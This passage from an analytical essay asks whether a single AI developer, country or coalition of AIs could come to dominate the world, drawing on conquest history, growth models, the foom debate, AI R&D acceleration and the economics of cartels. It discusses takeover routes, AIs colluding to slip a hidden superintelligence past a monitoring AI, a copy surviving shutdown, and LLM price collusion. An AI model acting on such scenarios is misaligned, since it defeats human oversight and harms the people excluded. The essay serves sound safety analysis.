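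The dates partly support him. Cortés had already taken the Aztec ruler hostage before smallpox arrived in 1520, and most of the population loss came over the following century. But the epidemic struck the capital just before the final siege, and a few years later disease probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose death set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease probably made these conquests much easier and faster, but the role of local allies is more relevant to AI.

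By Kokotajlo's count, about 98% of Cortés's army were native allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. This makes the conquest less startling, because tens of thousands of soldiers with some Spanish help defeated an empire that many of its neighbours hated. But it also supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, since Spain ended up ruling these allies. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join Cortés and could not know how many more Spaniards would follow.

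Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, but some expeditions failed badly. The Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez marched inland in Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four survived. A Chinese fleet drove off the Portuguese near Guangzhou in 1521. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden, and his ports gave him control of sea routes but not of the great land empires behind them. Kokotajlo's cases prove that a small force can sometimes win, which is enough to refute the simplistic model, but they do not establish how often this happens.

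The comparison also assumes that an AI's rivals would resemble the Aztecs, who knew nothing about Spain. Governments today know about Cortés, and people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. Governments might still misjudge a particular AI, especially if it was better than they were at predicting what others would do.

### A company that ruled India

The East India Company is the best-known example of a firm that turned into a government. English merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal, mainly because he had persuaded Mir Jafar, an enemy general, to change sides. The company received about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. In 1765 it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

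The company had severe trouble controlling its employees. It paid junior clerks as little as £5 a year and let them trade within Asia for their own profit. Many in Bengal used the company's customs exemption for their private goods, which ruined local merchants and helped start another war. Employees went home rich while the company nearly went bankrupt, and in 1773 it needed a £1.4 million loan from the British government.

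Copies of an AI that shared its aims would not do this, though the loss of private trade might be a disadvantage. The sociologist Emily Erikson argues that private trading helped the company grow, because captains who wanted to get rich found new ports and told others about them. Copies that all followed the same plan might miss such opportunities unless some were assigned to explore.

Parliament attached conditions to the loan and began to regulate the company in 1773. It gave a government board control over the company's political decisions in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British Crown took over the government of India. The company could defeat Indian rulers, but its directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London, where they were subject to a stronger government.

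An AI company would be in a similar position as long as a capable government could reach its data centres, owners and staff. The East India Company's history also suggests how such a firm might escape control. The company became dangerous where nobody stronger could supervise it, and the British government took decades to bring it under control, even though its orders and reports travelled by ship, slowly enough for both sides to adjust. An AI company could grow much faster than a parliament could pass laws.

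### Deterrence and dependence

Since 1945, nuclear weapons have given weak states protection that Qin's and Rome's victims did not have. North Korea produces well under a thousandth of the world's output, but it has perhaps 50 warheads, and nobody has tried to conquer it since it built them. An American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads, so an attacker would have to find nearly all of a rival's submarines to be safe from retaliation. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but for most of that time it had only a few dozen bombs, and it did not want to start another war.

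An AI actor might overcome nuclear deterrence if it learned to track submarines, intercept missiles or disrupt the systems that control them, though it would have to be nearly certain of success. It could also be harder to deter than a government, which fears losing its people, because copies of the AI stored in many places might survive an attack that destroyed the country where it started. But it would still need chips, power stations and factories, most of which are easy to find and slow to replace. If its data centres were spread across many countries, retaliation would also harm people who had nothing to do with the conflict.

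Deterrence works best against invasion. A country is unlikely to start a nuclear war over another's gradual takeover of its industries. Carvalho worries that a few American companies could dominate other countries this way. If they supplied most of the world's artificial labour, he argues, they could cut off any country they chose, which would be equivalent to a labour strike there. They would not need to occupy the country or pay anyone to govern it. He wants other advanced countries to develop their own AI systems to preserve the balance of power. They could do this easily if human-level AI turned out to be cheap to build and run.

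Carvalho also compares AI with colonialism, though he is concerned more with the collapse of people's skills than with military conquest. Colonial rule took indigenous people's land and children and suppressed their customs, and many communities lost ways of producing and living together that had lasted for thousands of years. He thinks AI could cause a similar loss without anyone intending it. A student who reads that an AI now beats 85% of human programmers has less reason to learn programming. The next generation is then less skilled, so firms have more reason to use AI, and young people have fewer skilled adults to learn from.

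If this happened, countries without their own AI would find it harder and harder to resist those that had it, because they would lack the engineers to build an alternative. But the comparison is loose, because colonial governments used force, which did much of the damage, rather than just competing with better tools. Carvalho's own account of the board game Go is also evidence against a collapse. After an AI beat one of the world's best players in 2016, people studied its play and changed their own, and in 2023 a human player beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. He presents the collapse as an unlikely worst case. It would be most plausible in jobs where people learn mainly because they expect to be paid for the skill.

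## Whether one actor could outgrow all the others

A country or company could also come to control more than all its rivals combined without threatening anyone, if it grew faster than they did for long enough. If one economy is twice as large as another and both grow by 3% a year, the first will still be twice as large after a century. If the first grew by 4% instead, it would be about five times the size of the second by then. But few countries have kept such an advantage for a century, partly because those that fall behind can copy the leader.

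The result changes if an economy grows faster as it gets larger. Today a country that becomes richer does not automatically get more workers, and people in rich countries usually have fewer children. An economy that ran on AIs and robots could spend its output on making more of both, which would then produce more output.

Suppose an economy's output Y grows according to

dY/dt = 0.03·Y^1.5

Its growth rate is then 0.03·√Y, which rises with size. An economy of size 1 starts by growing 3% a year and an economy of size 2 starts at 4.2%. If output is Y₀ at the start, then after t years it is

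Y = Y₀ / (1 − 0.015·√Y₀·t)²

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 30 | 15 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 87 | 6.3 | 14 |
| 45 | 970 | 9.5 | 102 |

The gap grows slowly at first and then very fast. After about 47 years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe growth until land, energy or new ideas run short. The exponent of 1.5 is an assumption, and large economies today do not reliably grow faster than small ones. With an exponent of 1, the larger economy would stay twice the size of the smaller one.

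### Could a country do it?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to the country that leads in AI. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, describes the post as speculative. The post uses a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so its economies separate even faster than the ones above. In the simplest version, countries do not interact, and the one that starts out largest eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, and it leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

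Trade is the most basic problem for this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. Suppose the leader has an economy of size 2 and three other countries each have an economy of size 1, so the leader starts with 40% of the total. Under the formula above, its share rises to 60% after thirty years if none of the four trade, but falls to 20% if the other three trade with one another and grow as a single economy of size 3. So if the rest of the world trades freely, a country can outgrow it only by already producing more than the rest of the world combined.

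The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that to more than half. It argues that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (The calculation must multiply the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now 1 to 3, since eight times a quarter would be more than the whole world's output.) The comparison is weak because, by Maddison's estimates, Britain's share grew eightfold only if one counts from around 1500, long before there were factories. Between 1700 and 1870 it roughly tripled, and a similar gain would leave the United States only just above half. Britain also took more than a century to make its gains, and the United States overtook it soon afterwards.

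A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods such as advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a deal that preserved its advantage. Forethought argues that if economies were doubling every year or even every week, a short setback would be worth accepting for lasting dominance.

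But the damage need not be equal. Suppose the leader has 55% of world output, and losing its foreign suppliers cuts its output to a third, while the other countries still trade among themselves and fall only to half. The leader now has about 45% of world output, so the formula works against it. The countries that make the hardest parts of the supply chain would have the most to gain from staying together.

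### Keeping others from copying

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that one actor could outgrow all the others, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that did about as well on maths and programming tests. Forethought points out that merely announcing o1 made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on its answers. Foreign engineers can also take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy.

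A government that wanted to stop this would have to prevent its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad, and Forethought expects the companies to resist. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An AI might tell workers in Germany how to convert a factory to make robots. Those robots would build the next generation of robots there, so much of the new industry would grow outside the United States. If several American companies competed to sell the AI, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

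The leader in AI has to choose between growing fast and keeping its advantage. Selling its AI to everyone brings in the most money but lets buyers learn from it, while refusing to sell leaves the AI with too few factories to work with. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. It suggests that this effort might come from a small group that had seized power in the United States, or from the United States and its allies, who could extend the current limits on AI chip exports to hold back authoritarian countries.

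Each of these answers has a weakness as an argument that a single actor could dominate. A group able to run the whole American economy with obedient AIs would already have overcome most of the obstacles inside a country, so much of the difficulty in Forethought's scenario lies in carrying out the coup. An alliance that outgrew its rivals would contain dozens of governments, each able to leave or sell to the other side. If the alliance won, one group of states would dominate, but the world would still have many independent actors.

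Forethought also considers whether members of the winning group would have reason to fear each other. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the world's output, and 51 of them cut off the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on until only two were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might hold the group together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The last reply is the strongest. Ideology is less dependable. China and the Soviet Union were communist allies in 1950, but their soldiers were fighting each other on the border in 1969.

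Even a successful leader might not stay ahead. If technology has limits, the leader would eventually reach them and slow down, and the others would catch up. Forethought argues that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes unused. A country with 90% of the world's output could claim 90% of the solar system and keep that share after the others had caught up technologically. Its share would rise further only if arriving first let it claim far more than its share of the economy. Forethought doesn't try to settle whether it would.

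### Could a company do it?

Forethought thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but finds the possibility "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. This would give it nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, but it would still need machines and buildings to produce things, and Forethought values the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion.

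Suppose the company buys $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and has nine months before a rival catches up. If they can make copies of themselves once a month, the company will have $512 trillion worth by then. At one doubling a year, which Forethought estimates for the period just after AI can do everything people can do, the same growth would take nine years, and everyone else's stock would be growing too. Forethought later revised the post to say that rapid improvements in AI software might come first and make faster doubling more likely.

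A company would coordinate its decisions better than a country does and could more easily refuse sales that helped its rivals. But it would be building enough industry to alarm any government, and it would not control the army or courts of the country where it was building.

### The argument about foom

Hanson has long argued against foom, a scenario in which a small AI project would outgrow everyone else within months. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their exchange about it, which took place on a shared blog, mostly in 2008.

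Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. The company has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret and continue making them until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He said that in human history, at most three bursts of tools improving one another had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

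The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated linked documents, email, video calls and a mouse to an audience that had never seen a mouse before. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools had not made it much more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have changed this for the team. Most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

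Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but the people still did all the thinking. Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2008 that this was the important difference. In his view, history is a series of processes that search for good designs. Natural selection designed cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People invented science and writing with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. In each case the designer hardly changed, and on the rare occasions when it did, as with the evolution of sex, progress became faster. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the designer, and each improvement would help it make the next.

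Yudkowsky considered whether each further improvement would take exponentially more work. He argued against this on the grounds that natural selection had gone from earlier apes to humans under roughly constant pressure, and later steps had not taken exponentially longer. The comparison is loose, and he partly conceded this by calling such analogies good only for qualitative predictions. Hanson objected that economists had tested their understanding of innovation for decades, while Yudkowsky was relying on a new, untested theory.

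Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about what lets the winner of a technological race pull far ahead. Hanson said a lead widens when, for example, early wins make later ones easier or quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards and depend on one another's supplies. He thought farming and industry had produced smaller gaps between competitors than some earlier changes because information had become harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

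In 2017 Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias that foom requires a team that starts out tiny to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, including all the similar teams. It is not enough for machines to become very smart, or for a world full of them to innovate much faster. His book *The Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one team could pull ahead like this, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in full in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson says, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that proposals for new designs were becoming rarer, that better methods seemed to follow better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that Hanson states such claims more strongly than the works he cites support.

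Some of this has aged badly, because one change in design mattered a great deal. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that nearly all leading language models now use, either directly or in a derived form. But Google published it, and within about a year OpenAI was using it too, which is how Hanson expected innovations to spread. Also as he expected, no tiny team has taken over the field, since the leading systems need huge numbers of chips. J. Storrs Hall, who also doubted foom, commented under Muehlhauser's post that AI would speed up when it began to work well enough to attract money and talent, as aviation did after the Wright brothers. This fits the years since then quite well, and many competitors can share that kind of acceleration.

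The companies that now lead in AI are large compared with Hanson's small team but tiny compared with the world economy. Whether one of them could outgrow all the others depends on how far ahead it is and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Leads among AI developers are currently short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to describe the leads as short. But recent releases also suggest a close race. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and nine days later Google released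 one that it said ranked first on an index of coding ability.

Growth in sales does not favour the largest company either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch a rival ten times its size in a little over two years. In the formula, by contrast, the largest grows fastest. Todd also asked whether Anthropic could keep up its rate once it made up most of the total. If it did, it would begin to look more like a leader pulling away.

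Public releases may understate the gaps between developers, because developers use some of their best models internally for months. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which quotes him and is very critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company can check its dates.

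### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on this question comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks in late 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The estimate included three internal models better than any the public had seen.

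METR was confident that training models with more computing power did not explain the speed-up. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted so long. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.) People still directed the work, though METR saw some signs that AIs would soon contribute more on their own.

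Readers cannot check much of this in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removals are a small piece of evidence about copying, since Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what METR saw. The figure of 1.9 also concerns well-specified tasks, which are easier to test than the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

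Anthropic's position is close to METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In November the company told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the one to investors is about the company's direction and the earlier one is about a single model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further and finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

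Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers must be working to produce such a change. An AI's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three. Better software comes from researchers' work and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, progress in software rises with the square root of each, so tripling it without extra chips takes nine times as much work.

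She estimates the original increase in work at four to nine times, but thinks the figure must now be nearer ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This fits reports from Anthropic's staff that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average. However, in an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but self-reports are still unreliable.

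Figures from OpenAI suggest a smaller effect there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% when the agents monitored training runs to 25% when they wrote code for running models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that answer would mean the agents made each person about two-thirds more productive, far less than ten times. Researchers may not have thought about the question this way, and Anthropic may be further along. Cotra's simple model may also overstate how much extra work the change required.

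If Cotra is right, AI progress could speed itself up, since better AI accelerates the research that produces better AI. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Cotra's own model includes diminishing returns. Doubling software's contribution again, from three units to six, would take 36 times the original amount of work, and total progress would rise only from 2 times the old pace to 3.5 times. Copies of an AI could supply a lot of work, but they would need chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

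### How a short lead could become a large one

None of this shows that Anthropic is getting further ahead, because METR did not study other developers, and they may be speeding up just as much. But even if they all speed up equally, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability. Suppose one developer is always three months behind another. If both start working ten times as fast, the gap between them grows from three months of progress to thirty, measured at the old pace. For comparison, Anthropic's models took about two years, from late 2023 to late 2025, to go from a chatbot that could not look at a photo to one that, according to the company, could program on its own for more than 30 hours.

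A developer's lead in time could also grow. If it keeps its best model to itself, rivals cannot train on the model's answers, which has been one of the main ways AI has spread. The richest developer could also buy more research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth. But a developer that sold nothing would have trouble paying for this much AI, so it faces much the same choice as Forethought's leading country.

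The lead could also shrink if followers use their own AIs to work out what the leader did, or if the leader runs out of easy ideas first. Governments may also slow the leader down. Amodei wants American law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Two 90-day waits would take six months, about as long as the shorter leads over Chinese developers that he described, though developers could do other research in the meantime. If Chinese developers had no such rule, it might change who leads rather than keep everyone level.

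A developer with a large lead in AI would also need time to turn it into a large share of the world's resources. If factories and robots double once a year, they grow by only about 19% in three months. A developer with a three-month lead could not outproduce the rest of the world before its rivals caught up, unless its factories could copy themselves far faster than Forethought expects. It might have a better chance of defeating its rivals than of outgrowing them, since a cyberattack does not need new factories.

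## Whether separate AIs would merge or collude

An actor that can neither outgrow nor defeat its rivals might still combine with them. Companies do this by merging or by forming a cartel, in which they stay separate but agree to keep prices high. Neither has ever given one firm control of an economy. The reasons matter for AI because some depend on governments and others on how hard it is for companies to trust one another.

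### Why mergers and cartels stopped short

American oil refiners tried to limit competition by agreement in the early 1870s, but the agreement collapsed in 1872. John D. Rockefeller, the president of Standard Oil, dismissed such deals as "ropes of sand". *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) describes how he then took over his rivals. The railroads planned to give a few chosen refiners discounts on their own shipments and a payment for every barrel their competitors shipped. Protests from oil producers stopped the plan within months, but by then Rockefeller had persuaded nearly all his rivals in Cleveland to sell to him. Standard's share of the American industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the decade.

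Agreements like the one that failed in 1872 are fragile because each member can gain by cheating. Suppose n firms share a monopoly's profit equally. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes almost the whole profit until they notice, and then a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ be what a dollar is worth today if it arrives only after the time it takes to notice. Staying loyal pays if

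δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

If cheating goes unnoticed for a year and a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, a cartel of up to twenty firms can last. If the other firms notice within a week, a cartel of about a thousand could last.

Real cartels do much worse than this, partly because a member whose sales fall can't tell whether somebody cheated or customers bought less. Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. A third of them had a plan for compensating members whose sales differed from their allotted share, and these were much less likely to break up. Those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. The two economists' earlier survey, *What determines cartel success?* (2006), concluded that cartels last about five years on average, though some last for decades. Cheating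 ended some of them, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems.

### How much is owed to the law

Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, largely in response to Standard Oil. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust that held its acquisitions together, but Standard kept its monopoly by reorganizing in New Jersey. The US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

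By then Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, largely because new companies had grown up around oil discoveries in places such as Texas. United States Steel is a clearer case, because nobody broke it up. It made about two-thirds of American steel when bankers created it through a series of mergers in 1901, and less than half by 1920, when the Supreme Court refused to dissolve it.

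Antitrust law has also encouraged mergers. It lets one company set prices for all its divisions but usually forbids separate companies from agreeing on prices. Paul (2023), in *On Firms*, argues that early Sherman Act rulings and changes in state law helped cause a wave of mergers. Lamoreaux reports that about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between 1896 and 1904, and that about a third of the combinations started with more than 70% of their markets.

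In Germany, by contrast, the highest court ruled in 1897 that cartel agreements were binding contracts, and by about 1930 the country had more than 2,000 cartels. Some of their members merged into giants such as the chemical company IG Farben, but German industry did not become one firm. This suggests that antitrust law only partly explains why no firm has dominated the world economy. Without it there would probably have been more monopolies in single industries, but new competitors and quarrels between cartel members would still have limited them.

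Governments still catch only some cartels. The US Department of Justice prosecuted more than 500 between 1961 and 2013 (Levenstein and Suslow 2015, *Price-Fixing Hits Home*), but most estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* imply that between 10% and 33% of cartels are ever uncovered. Enforcement makes a difference, however. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became more likely to break up after 1995, when authorities began pursuing international ones more aggressively. That campaign began after an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, an American food company, helped the FBI investigate a cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive.

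Courts could apply the same antitrust laws to companies that use AI, since these companies have owners, bank accounts and offices. They would have more trouble with AIs that colluded while their owners remained rivals, because there might be no incriminating emails and no unhappy executive willing to testify. The authorities would probably need AIs of their own that the colluding ones could not win over to detect the pattern. If the AIs controlled armies or belonged to governments, no court could enforce antitrust law against them.

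### How two AIs might merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, thought AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do. Companies that merge no longer have to bargain with each other, but they take on an agency problem that lasts as long as the merged company. Two AIs could instead build a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their aims, and then give it everything they owned. Each would have to check the new AI only once, while they built it. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

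Suppose AI A wants as much computing power as possible and AI B wants as much wildlife as possible. There are 50 units of desert and 50 of forest. A unit of desert is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a unit of forest is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, so the whole territory would be worth 200 to either of them. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war destroys a fifth of the land's value, so the winner gets 160. On average, A would get 96 from a war and B would get 64.

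Now suppose they build a successor that gives A's aim a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, to match their chances in a war. The successor uses each piece of land for whichever purpose scores higher after weighting. Desert scores 1.8 for computing and 0.4 for wildlife, while forest scores 0.6 for computing and 1.2 for wildlife, so the successor fills the desert with data centres and keeps the forest for wildlife. Each aim scores 150, so A and B both do far better than they could expect from fighting.

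They could reach the same result without merging, by dividing the land 60:40 and then trading forest for desert. But each would still have to guard against the other, and if that took a tenth of what each had, they would end up with 135 apiece. Unlike a merger, this arrangement would also leave them with the problem Fearon described, that a stronger side may not keep its promises.

A weighted average can leave one side with nothing. If A were strong enough to insist on a weight above 0.75, the successor would turn the forest into data centres as well. It would do the same at the original weights if somebody later made forest five times as useful for computing. B would want protection against this, such as a guaranteed minimum of forest. The AIs would have to foresee what might go wrong, as people do when they write contracts, and would have only one chance to get the terms right.

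### What a merger requires

Each AI needs to learn the other's true goals, ideally by reading its code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how reading code can make cooperation safe, even in a game where each player normally gains by betraying the other. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise betrays it. The two programs will cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

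That works for a program a few lines long. A modern AI consists of billions or trillions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and researchers can't yet read its aims from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses this difficulty in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, but he expects superintelligences to be able to reason about each other's code. Developers already combine AI models by averaging their numbers, and the result often has some of each model's skills. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether this also averages their aims.

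The AIs must also be sure that the successor is the one they agreed on. They could build it together in a place they both monitor, but if they trained it the way developers train AIs today, they could be no surer of what goals it had learned than developers are now. If they got this wrong, they would lose everything they owned.

An AI might also hand over its data centres and agree to be shut down, but hide a copy of itself to start again. The parties could reduce this danger by transferring resources gradually, so that neither gained much by cheating at any stage. A hidden copy with no chips or money would be a small threat unless it could steal some.

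Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change their own aims. A group of them could adopt the same combined aim if a trusted third party checked that each of them did. He noted that this might not produce a singleton, because the last two groups would have no third party left.

Finally, the AIs would need to control what they wanted to combine. An AI that runs a company's warehouses can't legally give them away, and its owners could shut it down for trying. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) pointed out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that does not. He thought this was a drawback of such designs, because AIs that can merge may outcompete those that can't. So owners who keep control of their AIs can prevent a merger, but they may be outcompeted if other owners don't keep control of theirs.

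### People outside the bargain

Yudkowsky thinks that 20 superintelligences with different aims would naturally end up cooperating with one another and excluding humanity. People could not join because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so could not tell which of its promises to believe.

He also thinks having AIs watch one another would be useless. In his example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and designs a tiny machine for its human owners. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design. The first AI could hide the code for a new superintelligence in the design, and that superintelligence would divide the universe between them. The second AI would see what it stood to gain and approve the design, without the two needing to exchange a message.

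In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) calls it quite implausible that all AGIs would merge into one system and so escape the checks that competition provides. He expects AIs to have AI competitors and people to have AI advisers. When Kokotajlo compared people facing AIs to horses facing people, Hanson answered that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out serving particular horses.

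This is a good answer as long as owners can direct their AIs and replace disloyal ones. It is weaker if owners lose that control, because the AIs would then choose their own allies. Kokotajlo's other comparison, to the European powers in Africa, is harder to dismiss. Those powers fought one another repeatedly, yet they divided up Africa between them. An African ruler who relied on their rivalry for safety would have been wrong. But the same countries went to war with each other in 1914, so rivals can cooperate against outsiders without becoming one power.

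The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey expects something between these views. He thinks AIs will probably cooperate with one another more than with people, leaving people in a position like that of cats. Cats have trained humans to feed them and often to pay for their medical care, but humans also cooperate to have cats spayed without giving them a say. He doubts, however, that AIs will merge as neatly as Yudkowsky imagines. Their aims may not exist as an explicit formula, and each may suspect the others of lying about the code they run. AIs of roughly human ability may be worse at this than people, because evolution selected humans for their skill at understanding other humans. People might use the resulting delay to bargain for some of what they want.

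McCluskey also discusses Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion, which include using several different AIs to propose answers and others to criticize them, starting each task with a copy that remembers nothing, and telling each AI only what it needs to know. McCluskey gives these ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more lasting solution. He thinks people with a security mindset would happily accept the burdens, but a typical software developer would not. Starting each task without memories would also make it harder for AIs to build trust, though it would do little to stop the staple maker and the paperclip maker, which needed only a single exchange.

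Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people's property, so that people could live off their wealth like retirees. Dai replied that AIs that could merge would not need law to keep the peace. The law would then still protect people, but those with the power to uphold it would no longer need it themselves.

### Experiments on collusion

Nobody has yet seen AIs merge their aims, but researchers have repeatedly seen them collude on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products over and over. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages. They eventually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the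 other cut its price too, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next few rounds. With four programs, the share of the extra profit fell to 56%.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, so the result looked less worrying for real markets. But a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues found something similar. Where there were only two stations, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted pricing software.

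Language models learn to keep prices high much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, with instructions that did not mention collusion. Within 300 rounds, two copies were charging well above the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions, such as a reminder that lower prices sell more, affected how much they charged. American law generally punishes agreements to fix prices, not matching prices alone, so it might not cover programs that never communicated.

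In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could exchange messages, and that some models colluded more readily than others.

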